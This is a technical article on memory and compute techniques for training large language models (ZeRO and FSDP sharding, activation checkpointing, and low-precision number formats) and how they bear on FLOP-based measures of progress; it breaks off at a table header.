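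Mixture-of-experts models can also be split by expert parallelism, which puts different experts on different chips. Tokens then have to travel to their experts and back, so communication takes up more of the time. Newer schedules such as DeepSeek's DualPipe are designed to overlap this communication with computation. For dense models, where every token uses every parameter, good published practice is still roughly the 2021 recipe with a zero-bubble schedule in place of 1F1B.

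### What a FLOP count records

The best zero-bubble schedule of Qi and colleagues has 30% more throughput than 1F1B, so it would finish training their 28.3-billion-parameter model in about 77% of the time. The FLOP and the loss stay the same, so its compute-equivalent gain is exactly 1.

Asynchronous training can have a gain below 1. If a PipeDream-style run takes 10% more FLOP to reach a given loss but finishes 20% sooner, a laboratory may well prefer it, even though it would count as a regression if progress were measured only in FLOP.

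The model did improve in the 2019 *Megatron-LM* paper. Shoeybi and colleagues trained language models of 355 million, 2.5 billion and 8.3 billion parameters for the same number of steps with the same batch size. Perplexity on a Wikipedia test, which falls as the loss falls, went from 19.3 for the smallest model to 10.8 for the largest, compared with a previous record of 15.8. But the largest model also used about 23 times as many FLOP as the smallest, so an analysis based on FLOP would attribute the improvement to compute.

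The same paper reports one change that such an analysis could credit to algorithms. BERT, a Google language model that fills in missing words, had performed worse when researchers made it larger. Shoeybi and colleagues moved the layer normalization within each layer, after which training was stable, the loss was lower, and larger versions kept improving. This changes the loss at a given number of FLOP, unlike dividing the matrices, which is the paper's main subject.

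Yet training the 8.3-billion-parameter model required splitting it across GPUs in this way, or something similar, because the model's weights, gradients and optimizer state take up 133 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, and each V100 had 32 GB.

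## Sharding the optimizer state: ZeRO

Shoeybi and colleagues ran 64 copies of their largest model using data parallelism, so their cluster held about 8.5 terabytes of weights, gradients and optimizer state, 64 times what one copy needs.

Rajbhandari and colleagues designed ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer) to remove these duplicates while keeping data parallelism. Each chip still runs its own texts through the whole model, but it stores only a slice of the data that every chip would otherwise hold in full.

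This works for two reasons. First, Adam updates each parameter using only that parameter's gradient, momentum and variance, so a chip that holds these numbers for one slice of the model can update that slice without the numbers for other slices. Second, a chip needs a layer's weights only while it is working on that layer, so they can be stored elsewhere for the rest of the step.

### Three stages

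ZeRO has three cumulative stages. In the formulas below, N is the number of parameters and k is the number of chips that share the data. The last column gives the paper's own example.

| Stage | Data the chips shard | Bytes per chip | 7.5 billion parameters, 64 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism | None | 16N | 120 GB |
| 1 | Optimizer state | 4N + 12N/k | 31.4 GB |
| 2 | Optimizer state and gradients | 2N + 14N/k | 16.6 GB |
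| 3 | Optimizer state, gradients and weights | 16N/k | 1.9 GB |

In stage 1, each chip keeps all the 16-bit weights and gradients but only a sixty-fourth of the optimizer state. At the end of the step, it updates its own slice of the weights and sends the new values to the other chips. Stage 2 also shards the gradients, because each chip needs the averaged gradient only for the slice it updates. As the backward pass produces gradients, the chips send each part to the chip that needs it and free the memory. Stage 3 shards the weights as well.

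Stage 1 reduces memory per chip by at most a factor of four, because every chip still stores at least 4 bytes for each parameter. Stage 2 lowers that minimum to 2 bytes, for a saving of at most a factor of eight. With 32 GB per chip, stage 1 cannot train models above 8 billion parameters and stage 2 cannot train models above 16 billion, however many chips are used. Stage 3 has no such limit. For a trillion parameters on 1,024 chips, stage 2 needs 2,013 GB per chip and stage 3 needs 15.6 GB.

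### One training step under stage 3

Suppose the 7.5-billion-parameter model has 32 equal layers and trains on 64 chips. Each layer's 16-bit weights take about 469 MB, and each chip stores 7.3 MB of them.

1. Each chip receives different texts from the batch, as in ordinary data parallelism.
2. Before the first layer, the chips perform an all-gather: each sends its slice of the layer's weights to all the others, so that every chip briefly has the full 469 MB.
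3. Each chip runs its texts through the layer, keeps the activations it will need later, and discards the 63 slices that belong to other chips. Meanwhile, the chips can already be gathering the second layer. They continue in this way to layer 32.
4. In the backward pass, the chips gather each layer's weights again, starting with the last layer. Each chip computes a gradient for the whole layer from its own texts.
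5. The chips then perform a reduce-scatter, which adds up the 64 gradients but gives each chip only the part of the sum that matches its slice. Each chip discards the full gradient and the gathered weights.
6. After the backward pass, each chip runs Adam on its slice of about 117 million parameters. It does not have to send out the new weights, because the next step's forward pass will gather them.

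The original ZeRO design stored each part of the model on one chip, which broadcast it when the other chips needed it. The version described above slices every layer across all chips. It is closer to Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP), the implementation in PyTorch, a widely used open-source neural network library.

Tensor parallelism also divides every layer, but it leaves the weights where they are and sends activations between chips. *PyTorch FSDP* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) explains why moving the weights instead can be faster. A chip can't send an activation until it has computed it, and the next calculation has to wait for the transfer. The weights already exist when the step begins, so the chips can fetch them during earlier calculations. But each chip then needs room for a complete layer, or for whatever larger unit the programmer chooses to gather at once. In the example, the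 weights and gradients of one layer add about 0.9 GB to the 1.9 GB that each chip stores permanently.

### Half as much communication again

When the weights are sharded, chips must repeatedly send them to each other, but this adds less traffic than one might expect. In ordinary data parallelism, the chips average their gradients with an all-reduce. Efficient software performs this as a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather. Each chip sends about N numbers in each operation, or about 2N per step.

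Stages 1 and 2 use the same two operations, so communication still totals 2N, but they run the optimizer between them. The reduce-scatter gives each chip the gradient for its slice of the weights, the chip updates those weights, and the all-gather distributes the new weights instead of averaged gradients.

Stage 3 drops the all-gather at the end of the step but needs one during the forward pass and another during the backward pass. Including the reduce-scatter of the gradients, each chip sends 3N values per step, 50% more than in plain data parallelism. For the 7.5-billion-parameter model in 16-bit format, that is 45 GB instead of 30 GB.

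The 50% figure assumes that each chip processes its whole share of the batch at once. If the activations don't fit in memory and the chip has to split its share into micro-batches, it gathers the weights again for each one, whereas plain data parallelism can add up the gradients locally and communicate once. With four micro-batches, the gathering alone comes to 8N.

FSDP offers a compromise called hybrid sharding. A laboratory with 512 GPUs can divide them into eight groups of 64, with each group holding a complete copy of the model split across its GPUs. Each GPU then stores 1/64 of the model instead of 1/512, but it gathers weights only from GPUs in its own group, which may have faster connections to each other.

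### What Microsoft ran

Rajbhandari and colleagues tested stages 1 and 2 on 400 V100 GPUs, together with measures to save activation memory and prevent memory fragmentation. They did not test stage 3. For the larger models, they combined ZeRO with Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism, which they kept within each 16-GPU server.

The system ran models of up to 170 billion parameters. For models between 8 and 100 billion, it sustained about 15 petaFLOP/s on average, over 30% of the GPUs' peak. Megatron-LM alone was far less efficient once a model no longer fit in one server and had to use the slower links between servers. With a 40-billion-parameter model on two servers, it reached about 5 teraFLOP/s per GPU, less than 5% of peak. At 100 billion parameters, the combined system reached over 38 teraFLOP/s per GPU, and Rajbhandari and colleagues reported speedups of up to about ten times over Megatron-LM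 alone.

That comparison somewhat overstates ZeRO's advantage. To fit 100 billion parameters, the baseline split every layer across 128 GPUs in eight servers, which its designers did not intend, and the test included no pipeline-parallel system. The batch size was also 800 texts with ZeRO and only six without. Larger batches keep GPUs busier, and it is fair to credit ZeRO with freeing the memory they need, but nobody would train a 100-billion-parameter model on six texts at a time. Microsoft's *ZeRO & DeepSpeed*, the announcement of the software, gives a more modest speedup of three to five times for models of 20 to 80 billion parameters.

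Batch size also explains the paper's odd finding that doubling the number of GPUs more than doubled the speed. With more GPUs, each stores a smaller slice and has room for more texts. Between 64 and 400 GPUs, the total batch for a 60-billion-parameter model grew from 64 texts to 1,600. Rajbhandari and colleagues argue that these batches are still too small to slow down learning, but their speed tests don't measure learning.

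The results without tensor parallelism are easier to interpret. On 128 GPUs, ZeRO trained models of up to 13 billion parameters at over 40 teraFLOP/s per GPU. Plain data parallelism could train models of only up to 1.4 billion parameters, at less than half that speed. Switching from plain data parallelism to ZeRO takes only a few lines of code, whereas tensor parallelism requires changes inside the model's layers.

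Microsoft also used ZeRO to train a complete model, the 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG, which set a record for perplexity in early 2020. According to Microsoft, ZeRO tripled the throughput and allowed a batch of 512 texts on 256 GPUs, where Megatron-LM alone would have needed 1,024 GPUs. The announcement attributes these gains to stage 1 alone, but according to the paper, the run used the implementation with stages 1 and 2.

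According to the announcement, ZeRO also took Turing-NLG from "infeasible to run to feasible", because Megatron-LM could not divide the model's 28 attention heads among 16 GPUs. A model of the same size with 32 heads would not have had that problem, so the saving of 768 GPUs seems a better measure of what ZeRO contributed to this run.

### The trillion-parameter projection

The "trillion parameter models" in the ZeRO paper's title come from a calculation. Stage 3 on 1,024 chips would need 15.6 GB per chip, which would fit in 32 GB with some room for activations. The memory formulas had held up reasonably well in practice. For stage 1 on 64 GPUs, the calculated maximum was 7.6 billion parameters, and the largest model that ran had 6.2 billion.

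Even when a model fits in memory, training it can take too long. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimated that a trillion-parameter model would need 140 days on 1,024 GPUs to process only as much text as BERT did, and probably over a year with a more suitable dataset. They therefore aimed their first implementation at models of around 100 billion parameters, which hardware of the time could train in a reasonable period.

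### Using CPU memory and disks

Microsoft next used memory outside the GPUs. Each server in its tests had 0.5 terabytes of memory across 16 GPUs, 1.5 terabytes attached to its ordinary processors (CPUs), and 28 terabytes on solid-state disks. The first system, ZeRO-Offload, moved gradients and optimizer state to CPU memory but kept a full copy of the weights on every GPU, which limited it to 13 billion parameters on one server. *ZeRO-Infinity* (Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues, 2021) started from stage 3 instead and let each GPU keep its slices in CPU memory or on disk. At 20 bytes per parameter, which includes an additional 32-bit gradient, a trillion parameters take 20 terabytes and fit on one server's disks.

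The difficulty is speed. A V100 reads its own memory at 600 to 900 GB per second, but the link that connects it to the CPU carries only about 12. If data transfer and arithmetic do not overlap, the share of time a GPU spends on arithmetic is

efficiency = (a × b) / (a × b + peak)

where a is the number of FLOP per byte moved, b the bandwidth in bytes per second, and peak the GPU's achievable speed in FLOP/s. For weights and gradients, a turns out to equal the number of tokens a GPU processes per step, because each parameter requires 8 FLOP per token (including recomputed activations) and 8 bytes of transfers. With one text of 1,024 tokens, a bandwidth of 12 GB per second and an achievable peak of 70 teraFLOP/s, efficiency is only 15%. With 16 texts it would be 74%, but the activations for 16 texts may not fit.

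ZeRO-Infinity compensates for the slow link between CPU memory and each GPU by using all of the links at once. In the original ZeRO, one GPU would have had to load a layer from CPU memory and broadcast it, while the other 15 links in the server sat idle. ZeRO-Infinity instead gives every GPU a slice of every layer, so each loads its own slice and the GPUs then exchange slices over their much faster connections. While the GPUs compute one layer, the software gathers the slices of the next, copies the one after that from CPU memory, and reads a fourth from disk.

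On 512 V100s, ZeRO-Infinity trained a 500-billion-parameter model about as fast as a combination of data, tensor and pipeline parallelism. The combination ran out of memory at around 650 billion parameters, while ZeRO-Infinity could run models of up to 32 trillion. ZeRO-Infinity's throughput peaked at 49 teraFLOP/s per GPU and fell to 43 at 10 trillion parameters and 34 at 20 trillion. Rajbhandari and colleagues attribute the drop to small batches rather than slow disks. The batches were small because CPU memory had room for the activations of only 1.25 sequences per GPU.

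Nobody could have finished training such a model on this hardware. At 34 teraFLOP/s per GPU, 512 GPUs would need almost a century to train 20 trillion parameters on 450 billion tokens, the amount Narayanan and colleagues assumed for their trillion-parameter model. Microsoft's *ZeRO-Infinity and DeepSpeed* says that full training at 30 trillion parameters might require 100 times more computing power and bandwidth between GPUs. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small dataset, is a more realistic use. It takes much less compute but about as much memory if all the weights change. ZeRO-Infinity ran models of up to 100 billion parameters on one server at over 40 teraFLOP/s per GPU.

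### FSDP and current practice

Facebook (2021) released its own version of sharded training, FSDP, which PyTorch later adopted. PyTorch's developers reported 159 teraFLOP/s per GPU, or 51% of peak, for a 175-billion-parameter model on 128 A100s, and 27% of peak for a trillion-parameter model. These were speed tests on random data, with CPU offloading and a simpler optimizer than Adam, so they do not show that 128 GPUs could train either model properly. In another test, on 32 A100s, the largest trainable model had 3 billion parameters with plain data parallelism and 81 billion with FSDP, although the larger figure also depends on offloading.

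PyTorch has since replaced the original FSDP with a second version, FSDP2, and Ohio Supercomputer Center's *HOWTO* lists the original as deprecated from PyTorch 2.11. The original sometimes reserved memory for the next layer before freeing the last layer's memory, which caused spikes in memory use. *Chopper* (2025) credits FSDP2 with fixing this by sharding each parameter separately. Sharding alone is often enough for up to about 512 GPUs, according to *TorchTitan* (2024), which describes a PyTorch training system. Beyond that, gathering the weights takes too long, so engineers add tensor and pipeline parallelism.

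Smaller developers choose a ZeRO stage to suit the model. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) trained a family of Portuguese language models, using mainly plain data parallelism for those with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and FSDP2 for the one with 3.7 billion. With FSDP2, the developers kept the gathered weights after the forward pass, which avoids the second all-gather and is equivalent to stage 2. A single model of this size is little evidence of how the largest laboratories train theirs.

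Engineers are still finding inefficiencies. In *SS-HSDP*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that FSDP2 repeatedly copies weights in and out of temporary buffers and converts them to 16-bit format. Their framework ran up to 1.33 times as fast on 128 GPUs, but they had not released the code when they published the result.

They also describe a conflict between sharding and newer optimizers. Adam works the same wherever a slice begins or ends, but Muon, a recent alternative, updates whole matrices, and a slice boundary can cut a matrix in two. The chips then have to exchange the missing pieces before they can update it. If an optimizer of this kind reaches the same loss with fewer FLOP, a study of algorithmic progress will attribute the gain to the optimizer, even where a laboratory's ability to use it depended on the sharding software.

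### The same arithmetic, and a larger limit

ZeRO leaves the forward and backward passes unchanged. It removes some duplicate work in the optimizer, because 64 chips no longer all update the same parameters. But an update takes only a few operations per parameter per step, while the forward and backward passes take about six per parameter for every token in the batch, and the formula C ≈ 6ND leaves updates out. With the same model, text and batch size, the loss is the same apart from rounding, so the compute-equivalent gain at fixed model size is 1.

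ZeRO let laboratories save memory without changing Adam. The obvious alternative, switching to an optimizer that saves memory by keeping coarser statistics, might have done worse on this measure. Rajbhandari and colleagues note that such optimizers can affect how well training converges.

ZeRO increases the size of the largest model that fits in memory. Ignoring activations, a 32 GB chip can hold 2 billion parameters, so the limit under stage 3 is 128 billion for 64 chips and 2 trillion for 1,024. Under plain data parallelism, the limit is 2 billion regardless of the number of chips. PyTorch's increase from 3 to 81 billion parameters on 32 GPUs is about what one would expect from this rule, even if offloading contributed.

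Memory needs grow in proportion to the number of parameters, but training compute grows with the square of that number if the number of tokens per parameter stays constant. The 7.5-billion-parameter model from the first example took 64 A100s a little under ten days. A 128-billion-parameter model would take the same chips almost eight years. Finishing it in ten days would take about 18,600 chips. Even with 32 GB each, those chips would together have almost 300 times the memory needed for the model's weights, gradients and optimizer state.

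## Recomputing activations to save memory

ZeRO's three stages do not reduce activation memory, because each chip still keeps the activations for its own texts. Pipelines do not help much either. A pipeline with p stages gives each chip only 1/p of the layers, but under the 1F1B schedule the first chip holds activations for p micro-batches at once. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) points out that these two effects cancel, so the first chip stores as many activations as if it ran one micro-batch through every layer.

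Activation checkpointing, also called activation recomputation, saves this memory by discarding most activations during the forward pass and recomputing them during the backward pass. Unlike sharding, it adds substantial arithmetic, so it appears as a loss of efficiency when efficiency is measured by the number of operations performed.

### Why the backward pass needs activations

Most of a network's arithmetic has the form y = Wx, where x is a layer's input and W its weight matrix. When the backward pass reaches the layer, the chip already has g, the gradient of the loss with respect to y. It then computes

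gradient for W = g xᵀ, gradient for x = Wᵀ g

The gradient for x requires only the weights, which the chip still has. The gradient for W requires x, because changing a weight affects the output more when its input is larger. Backpropagating through functions such as GeLU also requires their inputs, since their slope depends on the input.

The forward pass produces activations from the first layer to the last, and the backward pass uses them in reverse order. The earliest activations therefore stay in memory the longest, and when the forward pass ends, the chip holds every layer's activations.

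For a standard transformer, Korthikanti and colleagues estimate the activations of one layer at

s × b × h × (34 + 5as/h) bytes

Here s is the number of tokens in a text, b the number of texts in the micro-batch, h the width of the layer and a its number of attention heads. GPT-3 has 96 heads and a width of 12,288. With texts of 2,048 tokens, 5as/h is 80, so each layer needs about 2.9 GB per text and all 96 layers together need 275 GB.

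### The square-root rule

Suppose a network has n layers and each produces one activation of the same size. The chip treats the network as a series of segments, each k layers long, and during the forward pass it stores only the input to each segment. This makes n/k stored activations, or checkpoints. When the backward pass reaches a segment, the chip runs that segment forward again from its checkpoint, keeps the k activations until it has the gradients, and then frees the memory. The most it ever holds is about

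M(k) = n/k + k

Longer segments mean fewer checkpoints but more activations to hold while working on a segment. The derivative, −n/k² + 1, is zero when k = √n, which gives a minimum of 2√n.

For 100 layers, the best segment length is 10, and the chip holds 10 + 10 = 20 activations instead of 100. Segments of 5 or 20 layers would each need 25 activations, so the exact length doesn't matter much.

Transformers violate the assumption of equal sizes, because a layer's input is much smaller than the activations computed inside the layer. In units of s × b × h bytes, the input to a GPT-3 layer takes 2 and the layer's activations take 114. The total for segments of k layers is 2 × 96/k + 114k, or 306 for one-layer segments and 324 for two-layer segments. Storing the input to every layer therefore uses the least memory, and most transformer software did this before 2022. It reduces the memory for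 one text from 275 GB to 7.7 GB.

### The cost of another forward pass

With full recomputation, the chips run every layer forward twice. The extra forward pass takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so the total rises from about 6ND to about 8ND. For the 7.5-billion-parameter model from earlier, it rises from 6.75 × 10²¹ to 9 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the chips perform arithmetic at the same speed, a ten-day run takes a little over thirteen days.

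Recomputation does not change the loss, provided that random operations use the same random numbers the second time. If training compute counts every operation performed, recomputation has a compute-equivalent gain of 0.75, because training without it reaches the same loss with three-quarters of the FLOP. If training compute means 6ND, the gain is 1. Ho and colleagues estimated progress from parameters and tokens, so their estimates could not include the extra operations. Legal thresholds for training compute raise the same question of whether to count them.

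Engineers accept the extra third of computation because the freed memory can hold a larger model or larger batches. In the GPipe tests, recomputation almost tripled the size of the largest transformer that fit on one chip.

### Schedules from automatic differentiation

The method comes from automatic differentiation, a field that develops software to compute the derivatives of other programs. Meteorologists, for example, want to know how a forecast depends on the initial state of the atmosphere, and their programs may run for a very large number of time steps. According to *Optimal program execution reversal* (Griewank and Walther, 2000), working backward through a program computes the gradient in at most five times as many operations as the program itself takes, regardless of the number of inputs. But the memory needed for intermediate results grows with the length of the computation.

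Griewank (2012) credits Charles Bennett with foreshadowing the solution in 1973, in work on Turing machines. *Optimal Checkpointing for Adjoint Multistage Time-Stepping Schemes* (2021) cites a 1992 paper by Griewank for the method of storing selected time steps and recomputing the rest. Griewank and Walther then asked which schedule needs the least recomputation when there is room for only c checkpoints. The answer depends on the binomial coefficient

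β(c, r) = (c + r)! / (c! r!)

which is the longest chain of steps that c checkpoints can handle if, as *New Algorithms for Optimal Online Checkpointing* explains, no step runs more than r times. The number grows very quickly. Ten checkpoints and ten repetitions are enough for 184,756 steps.

*Optimal Multistage Algorithm for Adjoint Computation* (Aupy, Herrmann and colleagues, 2016) credits Griewank and Walther with proving that this binomial schedule minimizes recomputation for a given number of checkpoints. That makes the schedule an algorithm in the textbook sense. The proof assumes that storing and reading a checkpoint takes no time. Aupy and colleagues found an optimal schedule for when some checkpoints are stored on a slower disk.

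Griewank and Walther also published a program that produces the schedules, *Algorithm 799* (2000). For l steps, it needs

r × l − β(c + 1, r − 1)

forward steps, where r is the smallest number for which β(c, r) is at least l. This does not include the forward computation that accompanies each step back. The program's test case has 14 steps and 3 checkpoints. Here r is 3, so the schedule takes 42 − 15 = 27 forward steps, or 1.93 times the length of the chain.

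The table applies the formula to the 100-layer network from the square-root example and counts the forward steps for the square-root rule in the same way.

| Schedule for 100 layers | Activations stored | Forward steps |
|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 100 | 99 |
| Square-root rule | 20 | 189 |
| Binomial, 13 checkpoints | 13 | 185 |
| Binomial, 7 checkpoints | 7 | 255 |

The square-root rule is therefore not optimal, even for a network that meets its assumptions. It uses segments of equal length and leaves each checkpoint's memory empty after the backward pass has used that checkpoint. The binomial schedule reuses that memory for the earlier layers, so it can make the early segments longer than the later ones.

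Griewank and Walther noticed that checkpointing might even save time. Recomputing some intermediate results in main memory takes more operations, but it can be faster than writing every result to disk and reading it back. Measuring progress by the number of operations would then count a change that made the program faster as a loss.

### Checkpointing in neural networks

In *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost* (2016), Chen, Xu and colleagues turned the idea into a general method for neural networks. They acknowledged that the idea was already known in automatic differentiation, though not widely. Their method uses the square-root rule for networks with equal layers. For other networks, a planning program adds up the layers' output sizes and starts a new segment whenever the total exceeds a memory budget. It tries several budgets and picks the best plan.

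On a 1,000-layer image-recognition network, the method reduced memory use from 48 GB to 7 GB. Training took about 30% longer on a single GPU, close to the expected third. Chen and colleagues also tried reusing the memory of results no longer needed, without recomputing anything. That cut memory use by a factor of two to three, but it still grew in proportion to depth, and the deepest version that fit on their best GPU had about 200 layers. For an LSTM on long sequences, recomputation reduced memory use more than fourfold beyond what reuse had achieved.

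These experiments measured memory and speed, with only 20 batches for each speed test, so they don't show that a 1,000-layer network is worth training. Chen and colleagues showed that applying the method recursively, with segments inside segments, could reduce storage to about log₂ n activations for an n-layer network, or about seven for 100 layers. They didn't expect recursion to be commonly used, because the forward computation would grow in proportion to n log n.

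One of their simpler suggestions was to discard only results that are quick to recompute. In an image-recognition network, that means keeping the outputs of the convolutions, which take most of the arithmetic, and recomputing the normalization and activation functions that follow.

### Selective recomputation and sequence parallelism

Korthikanti and colleagues at Nvidia applied the same principle to transformers. In the attention block, each head computes and stores numbers for every pair of tokens in a text. These numbers account for the 5as/h term in the memory formula, or 80 of the 114 units in GPT-3, but take little arithmetic to compute. Selective recomputation discards only these numbers, which saves 70% of GPT-3's activation memory.

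Korthikanti and colleagues estimate the extra arithmetic at 2.7% for GPT-3, which is probably too high. According to the operation counts in their appendix, repeating this part of attention once adds about 0.9%. Their formula appears to count it three times, as if the chips also repeated the backward pass. Both figures are far below the 33% for full recomputation.

They combined this with sequence parallelism, which removes duplicate activations that tensor parallelism leaves behind. When eight chips share a layer, each performs layer normalization on the whole text and stores the results. Each does the same for dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training. Both operations treat each token separately, so each chip can handle just an eighth of the tokens.

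The chips then have to gather the full text before each matrix multiplication and divide it up again afterwards. This does not increase the amount of data they send, because tensor parallelism already uses an all-reduce at these points. An all-reduce consists of a reduce-scatter and an all-gather. Sequence parallelism performs these two steps separately and does the normalization and dropout between them.

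The table applies their formulas to one GPT-3 layer and one text, with eight chips sharing the layer.

| Method | Activation memory per chip |
|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism only | 579 MB |
| With sequence parallelism | 359 MB |
| With selective recomputation | 327 MB |
| With both | 107 MB |
| Full recomputation | 50 MB |

Under 1F1B, the first stage of the pipeline needs 96 times these amounts. With tensor parallelism only, that is about 56 GB. On 64 chips, the weights, gradients and optimizer state take another 44 GB per chip at 16 bytes per parameter, so the total exceeds the 80 GB of an A100. With both new methods, the activations take about 10 GB and the model fits.

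In tests on a single layer of a 22-billion-parameter model, full recomputation added 39% to the running time, and the new combination added 4%. For models with 530 billion and a trillion parameters, the overhead fell from 36% to 2%. Complete training steps ran 29% to 32% faster than with full recomputation. On 512 A100s, the trillion-parameter model took 71.5 seconds per step instead of 94.4 and reached a model FLOP utilization of 56.3%. That test used no data parallelism, which would have added some communication. For the 530-billion-parameter model, going from 280 to 2,240 GPUs with data parallelism reduced utilization from 56.0% to 54.2%.

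### Longer texts and finer control

Recomputing attention adds little to the total arithmetic only when texts are short. Attention's arithmetic grows with the square of the text length, while the arithmetic in the rest of the layer grows in proportion to the length. In the 7.5-billion-parameter model, which has a width of 4,096, recomputing attention once adds 2.6% to the FLOP at 2,048 tokens but 28% at 131,072 tokens. *NSP* (2026), which describes a system for training on texts of very different lengths, says that in long-context training, recomputing attention adds much more overhead than recomputing most other parts of the network.

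Engineers have responded by choosing more precisely which activations to recompute. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a language model for texts of up to a million tokens, notes that conventional software keeps or recomputes the activations of a whole module at a time. DeepSeek's software lets developers mark individual arrays of numbers, which it then frees and recomputes automatically. A fixed plan can run out of memory when the text length or the model changes, so *TapeSAC* (2026) proposes automating the choice as well, by finding the plan with the least recomputation for any given amount of memory. *TapeSAC* also argues that large models still need checkpointing even when every form of parallelism is in use.

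*Know What You Need* (Ahmed and Oyallon, 2026) proposes recomputing only the parts of a layer that seem most important and approximating the rest. When two-thirds of the components in a 488-million-parameter model were recomputed, perplexity rose by 1.2% to 2.5%, depending on which layers were approximated. Skipping a third of the extra forward pass saves at most about 8% of all FLOP performed, so the tradeoff looks doubtful at this size. Because the method changes the loss, it would also affect estimates of algorithmic progress that ignore ordinary checkpointing.

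### Two ways to report utilization

Recomputation also complicates comparisons of how well laboratories use their chips. Model FLOP utilization leaves out recomputed work, whereas hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) counts every operation the chips perform. When two runs train the same model on the same chips, the faster run always has higher model FLOP utilization but may not have higher HFU.

Korthikanti and colleagues' 530-billion-parameter model, for example, ran on 2,240 GPUs with a model FLOP utilization of 54.2% using the new methods and 42.1% using full recomputation. Full recomputation raises the arithmetic by a third, so the hardware FLOP utilization for that run is 42.1% × 4/3. For the run with the new methods, the table uses the paper's estimate of 1.6% to 1.7% extra arithmetic.

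| 530 billion parameters, 2,240 GPUs | MFU | HFU |
|---|---|---|
| Selective recomputation and sequence parallelism | 54.2% | 55.1% |
| Full recomputation | 42.1% | 56.1% |

The run with full recomputation has slightly higher hardware FLOP utilization, although it takes 29% longer to process the same text. Its chips do more arithmetic per second, but a quarter of that arithmetic repeats earlier work. Using the lower estimate of selective recomputation's overhead, the faster run's hardware utilization would be about 54.5%, and the gap in utilization would be wider.

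Recent technical reports mostly exclude recomputation from the work they count. The *Beam Model Technical Report* excludes it from its figure of 21%, and *Innata-0* (2026), which describes a system for robots and video generation, also excludes it. But developers still have to decide what work the model requires. *Innata-0* reports 25% for its main network, or 31% if the count includes a separate, pretrained network that processes the video during each update.

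Hardware FLOP utilization is more useful for detecting measurement errors. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model on 256 GPUs whose training software reported 26% utilization, while counters on the chips indicated 34%. The software had not counted the recomputed forward pass. Including it raised the reported figure to 33% but did not make training faster.

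## Training in lower numerical precision

Storing each number in fewer bits saves memory and, on suitable hardware, speeds up arithmetic. The FLOP count stays the same, because a multiplication counts as one FLOP whether its inputs have 32 bits or four. But fewer bits mean coarser rounding, so low precision could change the loss, unlike pipelines, sharding and recomputation.

### Range and precision

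A floating-point format stores a number as a sign, an exponent and a fraction, like scientific notation in base 2. The exponent bits determine how large and how small the numbers can be (the range), and the fraction bits determine how close together they are (the precision). The table uses limits from NVIDIA for FP32 and FP16, and spacings from TU Berlin's *Mixed Precision* for the first three formats. The other entries follow from the formats' definitions.

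| Format | Exponent and fraction bits | Largest value | Smallest positive value | Gap between 1 and the next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 and 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 5 and 10 | 65,504 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 and 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.0078 |
| FP8, E5M2 version | 5 and 2 | 57,344 | 0.000015 | 0.25 |
| FP8, E4M3 version | 4 and 3 | 448 | 0.002 | 0.125 |
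| FP4 | 2 and 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

FP16 and BF16 both take 2 bytes. BF16 has about the same range as FP32 but is eight times coarser than FP16.

FP4 has only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Most weights and gradients are far below 0.5 and would round to zero, so 4-bit training software divides each block of neighbouring numbers by a shared scale factor, rounds the results to FP4, and stores the factor alongside them. For example, if the largest number in a block is 0.012 and another is 0.0034, a scale factor of 0.002 turns them into 6 and 1.7. The 1.7 then rounds to 1.5, which represents 0.003.

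Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) compares two such formats. MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 numbers and allows only powers of two as scale factors. In the example, the smallest power of two that keeps 0.012 within range is 1/256. Dividing 0.012 by it gives about 3.1, so the block never uses the values 4 and 6. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and stores each scale factor in FP8, plus a 32-bit factor for the whole array. This format fits each block more closely but takes 4.5 bits per number instead of 4.25. MXFP8 applies the MXFP4 scheme to 8-bit numbers.

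### The 2017 recipe

*Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues at Baidu and Nvidia, 2017, usually cited as Micikevicius et al.) describes how to train in FP16 without losing accuracy. The method stores weights, activations and gradients in FP16 for the forward and backward passes. Three measures limit the effects of rounding errors.

The first is a 32-bit master copy of the weights. Suppose a weight is 1 and each update adds 0.0001. The next FP16 number above 1 is about 1.001, so each sum rounds back to 1, and the weight is still 1 after a thousand updates. In FP32 it reaches 1.1. The optimizer therefore updates the FP32 copy, and the chip rounds that copy to FP16 for the next step. For a Mandarin speech recognition model, Narang and colleagues found that updating FP16 weights directly caused an 80% relative loss in accuracy, while training with the master copy matched FP32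 training.

Loss scaling keeps small gradients from becoming zero in FP16. The smallest positive number FP16 can store is 2⁻²⁴, so a gradient a quarter of that size, 2⁻²⁶ (about 0.000000015), rounds to zero. If the software multiplies the loss by 8 before the backward pass, the chain rule makes every gradient eight times as large. This one becomes 2⁻²³, which FP16 can store. Before the update, the software converts the gradient to FP32 and divides it by 8, which gives 2⁻²⁶ again. The object detector Multibox SSD failed to train in FP16 without scaling, and a factor of 8 was enough to match its FP32 accuracy.

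A loss-scaling factor that is too large pushes some gradients above 65,504, where they become infinite and would ruin the weights. Narang and colleagues suggested skipping any update in which this happens. Current software raises the factor after successful steps and lowers it after an overflow (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). BF16's wider range makes loss scaling unnecessary. However, BF16 loses small updates to a large weight even more easily than FP16, so the master copy remains useful.

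The third measure is to add up products in 32 bits. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of many terms, and FP16 can lose small terms when the sum is large. Just above 2,048, FP16 numbers are 2 apart, so repeatedly adding 1 to 2,048 leaves it at 2,048. The Tensor Cores in Nvidia's V100, which perform its matrix arithmetic, multiply FP16 numbers but can keep the running sum in FP32.

Narang and colleagues trained each network with the same settings in FP32 and in mixed precision. The table gives some of their results.

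| Test | FP32 | Mixed precision |
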